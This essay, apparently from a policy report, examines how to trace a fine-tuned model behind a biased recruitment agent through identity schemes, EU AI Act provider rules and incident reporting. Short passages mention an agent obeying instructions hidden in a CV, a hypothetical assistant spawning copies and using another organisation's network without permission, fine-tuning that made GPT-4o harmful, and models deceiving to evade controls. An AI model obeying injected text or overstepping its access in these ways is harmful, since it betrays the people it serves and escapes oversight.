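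In the invented chain, the woman in Lyon cannot test Cedar herself, because only employers have accounts. An investigator with an employer's account could submit the paired CVs and, if Cedar's output included written explanations of its rankings, compare them with text from Alder and other candidate models. A close match with Alder would justify asking the European firm which model it uses, but would not prove that Birch came from Alder. If Cedar returned only rankings, methods that compare wording would not work. An authority with the power to inspect the firm should therefore ask for Birch's weights, or at least its output probabilities. The firm may have neither if the US vendor runs Birch on its own servers.

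## Identifying an agent whose model or operator changes

If an authority obtains Birch's weights and proves that they came from Alder, it knows which model Cedar was running on the day of the inspection. But Cedar is an agent, and the European firm can change its behaviour without changing the model. The firm could instruct Cedar to favour recent graduates, which would place older applicants lower in the ranking even if Birch treated them fairly. It could let Cedar remember which candidates employers hired and favour similar ones. It could give Cedar a tool that looks up applicants' social media profiles, or permission to send rejections as well as rank people. It could also sell Cedar to another company, which would then make all these choices.

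The model can also change while everything else stays the same. If the firm replaced Birch, Cedar would keep its name, customers and access to their files. A finding against Cedar is much more useful if it identifies the part at fault, because replacing Birch would not correct a biased instruction, and a new owner would not remove an age penalty from the weights.

### Four levels of identity

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, distinguishes four things people mean by an AI system's identity. The last column applies them to Cedar.

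| Level | What it identifies | Usual evidence | In Cedar's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | A model card or a hash | Birch 1.0 |
| Agent | One configuration of instructions, tools and credentials | A published description, or a hash of the instructions | Cedar as the firm has set it up this week |
| Workload | One running copy of the software | A short-lived certificate | The copy that read the woman's application |
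| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed the system to do | An access token | The Lyon employer's permission to open its applicants' files |

An agent's model and its access credentials can change independently. If the firm replaced Birch, the model Cedar runs on, Cedar's identity at the model level would change, but the employer's access token would still work.

Workload identity has the most mature tools. Under SPIFFE, an open standard, software checks a running program before giving it a certificate. It can check details such as the account the program runs under and the hash of its software package. The certificate could distinguish the copy of Cedar that read the woman's application from a thousand others running at the same moment, but it would not show how that copy treats older applicants.

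Delegated authority is harder to track because agents pass work to other agents. Each agent should pass on no more permissions than it has, but Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets a service at the end of a long chain of agents verify who started it. If Cedar hired a second agent to check references, and that agent hired a third, a former employer contacted by the third agent might be unable to trace the request to Lyon.

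More broadly, they object that all these credentials identify an agent without verifying what determines its behavior. If an applicant hid instructions in a CV and Cedar obeyed them, Cedar's certificate and token would both remain valid.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) begin *How to Count AIs* by asking whom or what the law should hold responsible when an AI agent does harm. They imagine a home assistant that launches 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and a group of cheap Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

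Thin identity links each act to a human, so it would show who was behind the agent that approved the connection. Thick identity divides AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, so it would determine whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent or 18.

Arbel and colleagues think that the law will need thick identity because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. When an employee commits a crime that the employer could not have prevented, the law punishes the employee. To do the same with AI agents, it would have to punish the right one. They compare punishing the wrong agent to blaming Anna for whatever she or her identical twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one deters neither. The law therefore has to draw boundaries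 around shared goals, which may not match the boundaries between models or copies.

### The case for A-corps

One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. The owner registers it and gives a managing agent a secret cryptographic key. The manager can issue limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks each agent's signature and permissions against a public register. Anything an agent signs on the A-corp's behalf counts as the A-corp's own act, even if the agent has gone rogue.

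This provides thin identity fairly directly, since a signature leads to an A-corp and the register leads to its owner. The argument for thick identity has more steps:

1. AI agents pursue goals and adjust their behaviour when the costs change.
2. Whatever their goals, they need money and computing power to achieve them.
3. They can hold these resources only through an A-corp.
4. A court can take an A-corp's assets to pay for harm.
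5. A managing agent therefore has a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals.
6. A-corps whose managers choose badly waste their assets and close.
7. The A-corps that survive will therefore act like single agents with coherent goals, and the threat of damages will influence them.

The first premise fits a trading agent better than it fits Cedar. Arbel and colleagues reply to critics that an agent can respond to incentives without feeling fear or desire, as long as it behaves as if it had goals. But Cedar probably penalizes age because the model learned that pattern from old hiring decisions, not to achieve a goal. Taking Cedar's money would not change Birch's weights. It would give the European firm a reason to fix them, but the law needs only thin identity to give the firm that reason.

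Under the sixth premise, a badly run A-corp may harm many people before it runs out of money, and one that causes a single enormous harm may not have enough money to compensate the people it harmed.

The third premise is true only if someone enforces it. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, partly because victims often never chose to deal with the agent. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car could not have checked its registration first, and neither could the woman in Lyon. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that take significant actions to operate through A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. The state would run the register, but banks, online platforms and sellers of computing power would do much of the daily enforcement.

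This would probably work for Cedar, which needs paying customers. An unregistered agent would have trouble opening a bank account or renting computers, but a person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine may need neither. People who use AI to make child sexual abuse material will not register the models they use, and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it.

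### Dropping one A-corp and forming another

An owner might also abandon an A-corp with a bad record and start a new one. Arbel and colleagues promise to address "identity-switching", but none of their replies to objections deals with it. They do say in a footnote that the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage AI agents from setting up a new one for every copy of themselves. They acknowledge in another footnote that an owner could take out all the assets and close the company.

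They also favour limited liability, which means that owners normally risk only what they have put into the company. If an A-corp with assets $A$ causes harm $H$, and a replacement costs $c$ to set up, the owner who starts again loses about

$$\min(H,A)+c$$

If the A-corp has €50,000, causes €5 million of harm and costs €500 to replace, the owner loses €50,500, about 1% of the harm. Courts can sometimes make owners pay the rest, for example if they left the company with too little money or used it to hide fraud. Courts can also reverse transfers that an owner made to avoid paying creditors. But the victim has to sue first, and the owner may have nothing left.

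The register could discourage switching by listing every A-corp that an owner has had. It could also require a report when an owner closes an A-corp during an investigation, as the National Practitioner Data Bank does when a doctor resigns while under investigation. An owner could still register the next A-corp in a relative's name, so officials would need the power to look for the person who really controls it.

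Even if its owner is honest, an A-corp would be a poor guide to which model it runs. Arbel and colleagues want an A-corp to persist while every agent inside it changes, as an ordinary company outlasts its staff. That continuity helps someone with a claim for damages, but an A-corp with a clean ten-year record could switch to a derivative of Alder without having to change its entry.

### IDs for AI systems

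*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more modest scheme that tracks the model better. The scheme would give an ID to each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one chat session. An instance of Cedar might have the ID `cedar-3:84127`, where `cedar-3` identifies the system and `84127` identifies the instance. The ID would link to a description of the system, a database of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

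The company running the system would issue the ID and could sign it so other services can check where it came from. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that IDs would let people act against the particular agent causing harm, much as an operating system can restrict one program.

If the model changes, the system part of the ID should change too. A fine-tuned version should get its own system code with a link to the original's. Birch needs this link, but the scheme relies on a company that fine-tunes models for its users and can record what they did, whereas the US vendor downloaded Alder and fine-tuned it privately. Chan and colleagues also leave for later work the case where one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to a third party.

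A valid ID can also contain mistakes. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card since the first release. An ID linked to that card would have had a valid signature but an outdated description.

### Decentralised identifiers

An agent's operator can create a decentralised identifier (DID) from a cryptographic key without asking a central authority. The DID leads to a document containing the matching public key, so anyone can check that a message came from the key's holder. The holder can also present signed credentials from others, such as an auditor's certificate.

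A DID identifies whoever holds a key, so the model can be replaced without changing the DID. Some designs therefore add a hash of the model to the DID document. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hash is not enough in one earlier scheme, because the scheme relies on an outside issuer to certify the hash. An attacker who took over the issuer could have it certify a different model, and no check on the running agent would reveal the switch.

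Their own scheme also compares the agent's behaviour over time with what its declared model should do, and ties the agent to a human who grants it authority for a limited period. The behavioural check is a good idea, but new instructions could trigger it even if Birch stayed the same, and a similar model might pass as Birch.

The threat model also assumes that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. A DID alone therefore cannot stop an operator from discarding a bad record. Preventing that requires a lasting link between the operator and a person or company whose identity is harder to replace.

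### Registers of responsible persons

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object attached to at least one legal person, meaning a human or an organisation. Machine-readable legal documents would set out what the system may do, and software would apply them each time the system acted.

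Linking Cedar to the European firm would give the woman in Lyon someone to pursue, whichever model Cedar used. She would know which earlier findings to look up only if the entry also named the model and version.

| Proposal | What it stores | Who verifies it | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Owner, public keys and limits on authority | Banks and other businesses, using a public register | The A-corp continues unchanged |
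| Chan and colleagues' IDs | System and instance codes, with links to a description, incidents and related instances | The company running the system signs the ID, and other services check the signature | The system gets a new code |
| Decentralised identifier | Public keys, and sometimes credentials or a model hash | Anyone can check the signature, but outside issuers often vouch for the claims | The identifier can stay the same, though a stored hash will no longer match |
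| AULA | The AI system, its responsible persons and its legal limits | An independent registry, and software that checks each act | The responsible person can stay the same, so the entry should also record the version |

A-corps and AULA are more useful for finding someone to hold responsible, while Chan and colleagues' IDs are more useful for determining which test results apply. A register for tracking harm needs to do both, so it should have a lasting entry for the operator and, under it, a dated list of the agent's models and major changes to its instructions, tools and permissions. When the operator sells the agent, the old entry should link to the new one.

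### What is in use in late 2026

Companies can already identify running software quite well. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents in April 2026 and rated only one entry, SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work, as available for production use. The payments company Block has deployed both, along with OAuth, a common system for granting access. By November, Blycha and colleagues could also cite commercial products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which companies use to manage their agents' identities.

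Standards for agents that deal with other companies are less developed. Google's Agent2Agent protocol uses "agent cards", in which an operator lists an agent's name, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, but no third party confirms which model the agent runs on. In April, the security section of a draft internet standard for authenticating agents was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

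Many organisations do not use the tools they have. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. If several agents share a key, the key alone cannot show which of them opened a file.

Work on agent identity at NIST, the US standards agency, is at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. The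 centre has published a summary of the comments and will take further feedback on a rolling basis, according to the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

NIST has since started a series of blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles in October. None of this yet requires a company to record which model its agent uses.

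China keeps an official record of each public-facing generative AI service that registers under its filing rules, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency tells organisations to maintain a registry of trusted agents, according to Otsuka and colleagues. EU law also provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. An organisation's internal registry helps its own staff, but it would help a job applicant only if someone outside the organisation could consult it.

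### Privacy and small developers

An ID that stays with an agent everywhere can also be used to track its user. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, which let companies track people across websites. The times and details of an agent's actions could reveal who uses it, and a hacker or an overreaching government might obtain the records that link IDs to accounts. Companies might also rank users by their agents' histories and unfairly refuse service to some of them.

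Cryptography can solve part of this problem by letting an agent prove that it has a valid credential without revealing the credential's contents, but others may still see when the agent sought verification and from whom. Otsuka and colleagues see a basic conflict, since investigators need to connect an agent's actions over time and privacy requires keeping them separate.

The conflict is much less serious for Cedar than for a personal assistant. A company sells Cedar to other companies, so naming the operator and the model doesn't expose any private individual, and the ID doesn't need to contain anything about applicants. For personal agents, Arbel and colleagues suggest a system like card payments, where the shop sees that a card is valid and the bank reveals the customer's name only if the law requires it. That seems right, although it is hard to reconcile with their plan to record changes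 of ownership publicly.

Compliance would be hardest for small developers, because hobbyists and small open-source projects usually lack the staff that large companies have to issue and renew credentials. A rule that blocked every agent without approved credentials would therefore exclude some harmless agents because their makers lacked resources. Otsuka and colleagues add that employees whose agents get blocked often move them to unapproved channels, where nobody keeps a log.

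Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service for issuing IDs, like the one that issues security certificates to websites. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with limits on how often. Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version of their mandate that would cover only certain fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Recruitment should be on that list, because applicants cannot choose which agent reads their CVs. An agent that a hobbyist uses to sort photographs does not need a public record.

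Under such a rule, the employer in Lyon would receive an ID with Cedar's ranking and have to keep that ID. Even if the European firm replaced Birch the next month and sold Cedar the month after, the ID would still lead to Birch 1.0 and to the firm that ran Cedar on the day it ranked the woman. An investigator would still need evidence that the firm had named the right model. If the US vendor had never disclosed that Birch came from Alder, the record would go back only as far as Birch.

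## Who is answerable after a model is modified or moved abroad

An investigator can use an ID that leads to Birch 1.0 and to the firm running Cedar to identify the companies involved, but not to determine which of them must test the model, repair it or pay a fine. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 assigns those duties according to each company's role.

A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. An importer, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, is a company in the EU that markets a system bearing the name of a company from outside the EU. Providers have most of the duties, and the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruiting staff. Providers of these systems must assess their risks, check their training data for bias, write technical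 documentation and complete a conformity assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, have a person oversee the system and tell job applicants about its use. The European firm is Cedar's provider, and the employer in Lyon is its deployer.

### How a company becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act covers companies that take over a system someone else built. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

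1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Renaming a system is the easiest way to lose its record, but it also makes the new seller responsible for the system. The original company and the new seller can divide the work differently by contract, though, and a job applicant who never sees the contract may not know which company to approach.

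A company can become the provider of an AI system without changing the model's weights. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a company that licenses a general chatbot, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. That company has turned the chatbot into a recruitment tool and is now the provider of a high-risk system. The answer is less clear if its staff rank candidates themselves but use the chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. A strict rule that covered these uses would make many ordinary employers providers. Agents are a harder case, because an agent with access to a company's files might start screening applicants although nobody deployed it for that. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case because it depends on a person having chosen the new purpose.

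A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. In Schnurr's clearest example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. That probably counts. It is harder to say whether any of these changes would count alone:

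- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly changes how the system treats different groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

The last of these depends largely on which changes the provider anticipated in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. Providers of recruitment systems also carry out the assessment themselves, with no outside inspector. If the European firm wrote that Cedar would "use the best available language model", it could later argue that replacing Birch was part of the plan. That argument should fail if nobody had tested the new model for age bias, but in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines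 on the question.

The test is also applied to one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after it. A planned update to the first system could make the alarms less reliable without either system undergoing a substantial modification. An update to Birch could affect Cedar in the same way.

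### What the earlier provider still owes

When Article 25 makes a new company the provider of a system, the original company stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the new one. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this cooperation includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". An age penalty would clearly be a known limitation, so this is the closest the Act comes to requiring a system's record to be passed on with it. Authorities will be able to fine a company that breaks the rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

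However, the original provider can easily escape this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that really does not want its chatbot used to rank job applicants. But a company could put the same ban in every licence and keep earning money from customers who ignore it. A better rule would let the company refuse technical help but still require it to disclose the faults it knows about.

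These duties concern complete systems, and Birch may be only a model. In that case, a different part of Article 25 requires the US vendor and the European firm to agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor will supply. The exemption for free, open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The article does not specifically require the agreement to name Birch's parent, so the firm would have to ask for that.

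### The one-third rule

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their providers must document them, inform companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. The law firm Orrick pointed out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not address who has these duties after someone else fine-tunes a model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose an answer based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if

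$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose Alder's developer used $3\times10^{25}$ operations, which puts the line at $10^{25}$. If the US vendor used $10^{22}$ operations to make Birch, it reached only a thousandth of the line, so it does not become the provider of a general-purpose model.

If the vendor cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into Alder, the threshold depends on whether Alder is a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. If it is, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$. Otherwise, it is a third of $10^{23}$, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. Birch would fall below this lower threshold too, but only by a factor of about three.

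The Commission expects a modification above the line to change a model's abilities or risks significantly, which is plausible, but much smaller modifications can do so too. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give harmful answers on unrelated subjects by training it on only 6,000 examples. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. If Alder had 100 billion weights and each example had 500 tokens, the same experiment on Alder would take $6\times10^{11}\times3\times10^{6}=1.8\times10^{18}$ operations, less than a five-millionth of the line.

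Anysphere estimates that its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the Kimi base, or about nine times the threshold. If the estimate is right and Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Anysphere would be its provider in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

The line matters for tracking because a company above it must name the parent model in its public training summary, where the Commission's template has a field for this. The rules for general-purpose models do not require Birch's vendor to tell anyone about Alder. The threshold makes sense for expensive duties, such as documenting a large training run, but naming a parent takes little work, so that duty should apply to every derivative that a company sells.

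The guidelines are stricter about a developer's own changes. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run, including distillation and merging, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under this reading, Alder's developer could not turn Alder into a new model by fine-tuning and renaming it. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also do not cover liability, so they do not determine who would have to compensate a victim.

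### The 2026 amendments

Most of the rules for recruitment systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

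Systems already on the market by then may remain exempt for much longer, because the Act will apply to them only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline.

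Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases the condition as "substantially modified". This fits recital 177 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A change the provider planned for in the original conformity assessment would therefore not meet the condition.

The provider has a strong incentive to call a change minor. Suppose that full compliance would cost the European firm $K$, that an authority would fine it $F$ for wrongly avoiding compliance, and that the chance of getting caught is $p$. Looking only at the money, the firm gains by calling a significant change minor whenever

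$$pF<K$$

For a small or medium-sized company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. A hypothetical firm with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000. If compliance would cost it €200,000, complying is cheaper than risking the maximum fine only when the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. This calculation leaves out lost customers and orders to stop selling. But few authorities are likely to catch two-thirds of such cases, because outsiders often cannot tell that a hosted system has changed.

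It would also be hard to prove that the design had changed. A new high-risk system has a conformity assessment that an inspector can compare with the current version. A system sold before the deadline may have no such assessment, so the firm could describe the old design however it liked. The amendments could also discourage repairs. If removing the age penalty meant redesigning Cedar, the firm might leave the penalty in place to keep its exemption.

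Competition will limit this problem. Language models improve quickly, and a recruitment agent still using a 2027 model in 2030 would probably lose customers. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, most hosted agents will lose their exemption within a year or two. It should count, because a new model can introduce faults that nobody has looked for. Authorities could make the rule easier to enforce by requiring each exempt provider to file a dated description of its system, including the model's name and hash, by 2 December 2027. They could also let providers fix reported faults without losing their exemption.

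### Who supervises the chain

The amendments gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now has sole authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices in the EU, copy records, and order a company to preserve data or give access to its AI system. It can fine companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies involved, which gives authorities elsewhere names to search for.

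Three unrelated companies made Alder, Birch and Cedar. The AI Office supervises Alder, a national authority supervises Cedar, and neither clearly supervises the fine-tuning that produced Birch. If Alder's developer had also built Cedar, the AI Office could investigate the model and the agent together. The European Commission says national authorities can ask the AI Office to request a model's documentation, but the French authority would first have to learn that Cedar came from Alder.

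The EU's public database of high-risk systems would not tell them. Annex VIII of the Act lists what a provider must enter, including:

- its own name and contact details;
- the system's trade name and any other reference needed to identify and trace it;
- its purpose, and short descriptions of its data and how it works;
- whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled;
- the EU countries where it is available.

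The database has no field for the underlying model or its parents. A provider could mention Birch in the description, but does not have to. A search for "Alder" would therefore probably miss Cedar, even if every entry were accurate. Adding a field for the model's name, version and parent would make the database much more useful for little extra work.

The amendments instead shortened the entries for systems that do work on the high-risk list but that their providers consider exempt because they pose no significant risk. These providers must still register, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The European Union says this will cut costs. Authorities can still request the provider's full reasoning, but a researcher or job applicant cannot check it in the database.

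### When a model crosses a border

A company cannot avoid the AI Act just by having its offices outside the EU. The European Commission considers a general-purpose model to be on the EU market once someone offers it there commercially, even for free, including through a public download site. This rule would weaken an argument like DeepSeek's that it did not operate in Italy. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless their model qualifies for an open-source exemption. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe would still be difficult.

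A developer outside the EU can shift responsibility to its customers by clearly excluding the use of its model in Europe. A company that then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. If Alder's licence contained such an exclusion, the European firm could have to document a model that it did not train and may not know it is using. This at least puts responsibility on a company that a European authority can reach, and it gives the firm a good reason to ask which model Birch came from.

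The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 25. California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and concerns catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Alder falls below that threshold, and age bias in hiring is not that kind of risk. American applicants instead rely on discrimination law. In the Workday case, the judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a software company can be the employer's agent if the employer hands it part of the hiring decision. That theory could make a vendor answerable even without a rule about modified models, but the applicant has to identify the vendor and sue.

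China comes closer to recording lineage. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must file with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. An app that uses an already filed model goes through a simpler registration and must display the model's name and filing number. Users can therefore trace the app back one step, to the model it uses, which the EU database does not require. But the system exists largely to control content and covers services for the public, so it probably wouldn't apply to Cedar, which only employers can use. If a similar rule did apply, Cedar's page would name Birch but not necessarily Alder.

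Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. They looked at four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Binding rules mostly applied to companies that use or buy AI, and almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on the results. The study is a working paper, and its figures describe the rules as of 30 July 2026.

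Under these rules, an authority outside the EU might be able to penalise a local employer but have no power over the company that trained the model. It may also get less information than a European authority. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell one model everywhere but supply full documentation only to European customers, because paperwork is easy to vary by country. Others expect the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to set a worldwide standard, because it covers the model itself. That may happen with safety training, since developers would rather not maintain a separate model for Europe. But they can easily leave known faults out of the documents they give customers elsewhere.

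### Who answers for Alder, Birch and Cedar

The table assumes that Alder took $3\times10^{25}$ operations to train, that Birch took another $10^{22}$, and that the vendor sells Birch as a model for others to build on. If the vendor sold Birch as finished CV-screening software, the vendor would also be the provider of a high-risk system.

| Company | Role in EU law | Main duties | What the duties miss |
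|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Document and evaluate Alder now | It may not know that Birch exists |
| US vendor | Supplier of a model | Agree in writing what to give the European firm, from December 2027 | It need not report its fine-tuning to the AI Office |
| European firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Assess, document and register Cedar, from December 2027 | Cedar may be exempt if it was on sale earlier and its design has not changed |
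| Employer in Lyon | Deployer | Oversee Cedar and tell applicants about it, from December 2027 | These duties may not apply if Cedar is exempt |

Nobody is clearly answerable to a regulator for how the fine-tuning affected Alder's age penalty. Alder's developer did not do the fine-tuning, and the US vendor is far below the one-third threshold. From December 2027, the European firm would be answerable for Cedar's rankings, whatever their cause, but only if Cedar is new or has changed significantly. No company has a clear duty to connect the researchers' finding about Alder to Cedar.

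The woman in Lyon could sue the employer before December 2027, because EU equality law already prohibits age discrimination in hiring. If she established facts that suggested discrimination, the employer would have to prove that there was none. The finding against Alder could help her establish those facts. But the employer may not yet have to tell her that it used Cedar, and she would still need evidence that Cedar runs on a derivative of Alder.

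## What incident reports fail to connect

The woman in Lyon would have a stronger case if she could show that Cedar's ranking of her was part of a pattern. Products with other names may have applied the same age penalty to applicants at other companies. Authorities and researchers collect incident reports partly to find such patterns. An incident report is a notice to an authority or a database that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm.

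### What counts as an incident

Organisations define an AI incident differently, so they record different events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions:

- The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case, accepts alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, which can be indirect and includes violations of human rights and labour law. It uses the word "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.
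- The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
- California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury that results from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of it, or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

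A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, Cedar ranked a strong candidate last, but a recruiter noticed and moved her up. The table applies the four definitions to this event and two others.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the age penalty in a test of Alder | Probably not | Hazard | No | No |
| A recruiter corrects Cedar's unfair ranking in time | Yes, as near harm | Hazard | No | No |
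| Cedar's ranking costs a woman an interview | Yes, even if she only alleges it | Incident | Yes, if it breaches equality law | No |

The researchers' test is the best available evidence about the whole chain, but neither law would treat the test as an incident, because it harmed nobody.

Even the lost interview would be hard to classify under the AI Act. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that a company would have to list every relevant fundamental-rights obligation, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. The European firm would more or less have to conclude that its own product had broken equality law before it was required to report the incident.

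Sidhu and colleagues also describe an unsolved problem with how to count incidents. A database could record one incident or 400 if Cedar treats 400 applicants unfairly, and one or five if the same fault appears in five products. Schwab and colleagues cite figures from the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could mean more harm, more press coverage or a few faulty models behind many entries, and readers can't tell which from the totals.

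### Who has to report, and by when

The AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as Alder. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | Must it name the model, version and parent? | Does it apply now? |
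|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority in the country where it happened, which tells the Commission | The draft form covers the product and software version, not the parent | Formally since August 2026, but in practice from December 2027 for recruitment |
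| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The Act requires only "relevant information" | Yes |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | A short description, with no duty to give the parent | Yes |
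| RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State | As in California | From January 2027 |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm | None | The public | No | Yes, voluntary |
| OECD's AI Incidents Monitor | Nobody files; the monitor draws on news reports | Harm or hazard | None | The public | No | Yes, voluntary |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* makes the 15 days an outer limit. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This last rule is useful for hosted products, because a company could destroy the evidence by replacing the model on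 the day of a complaint.

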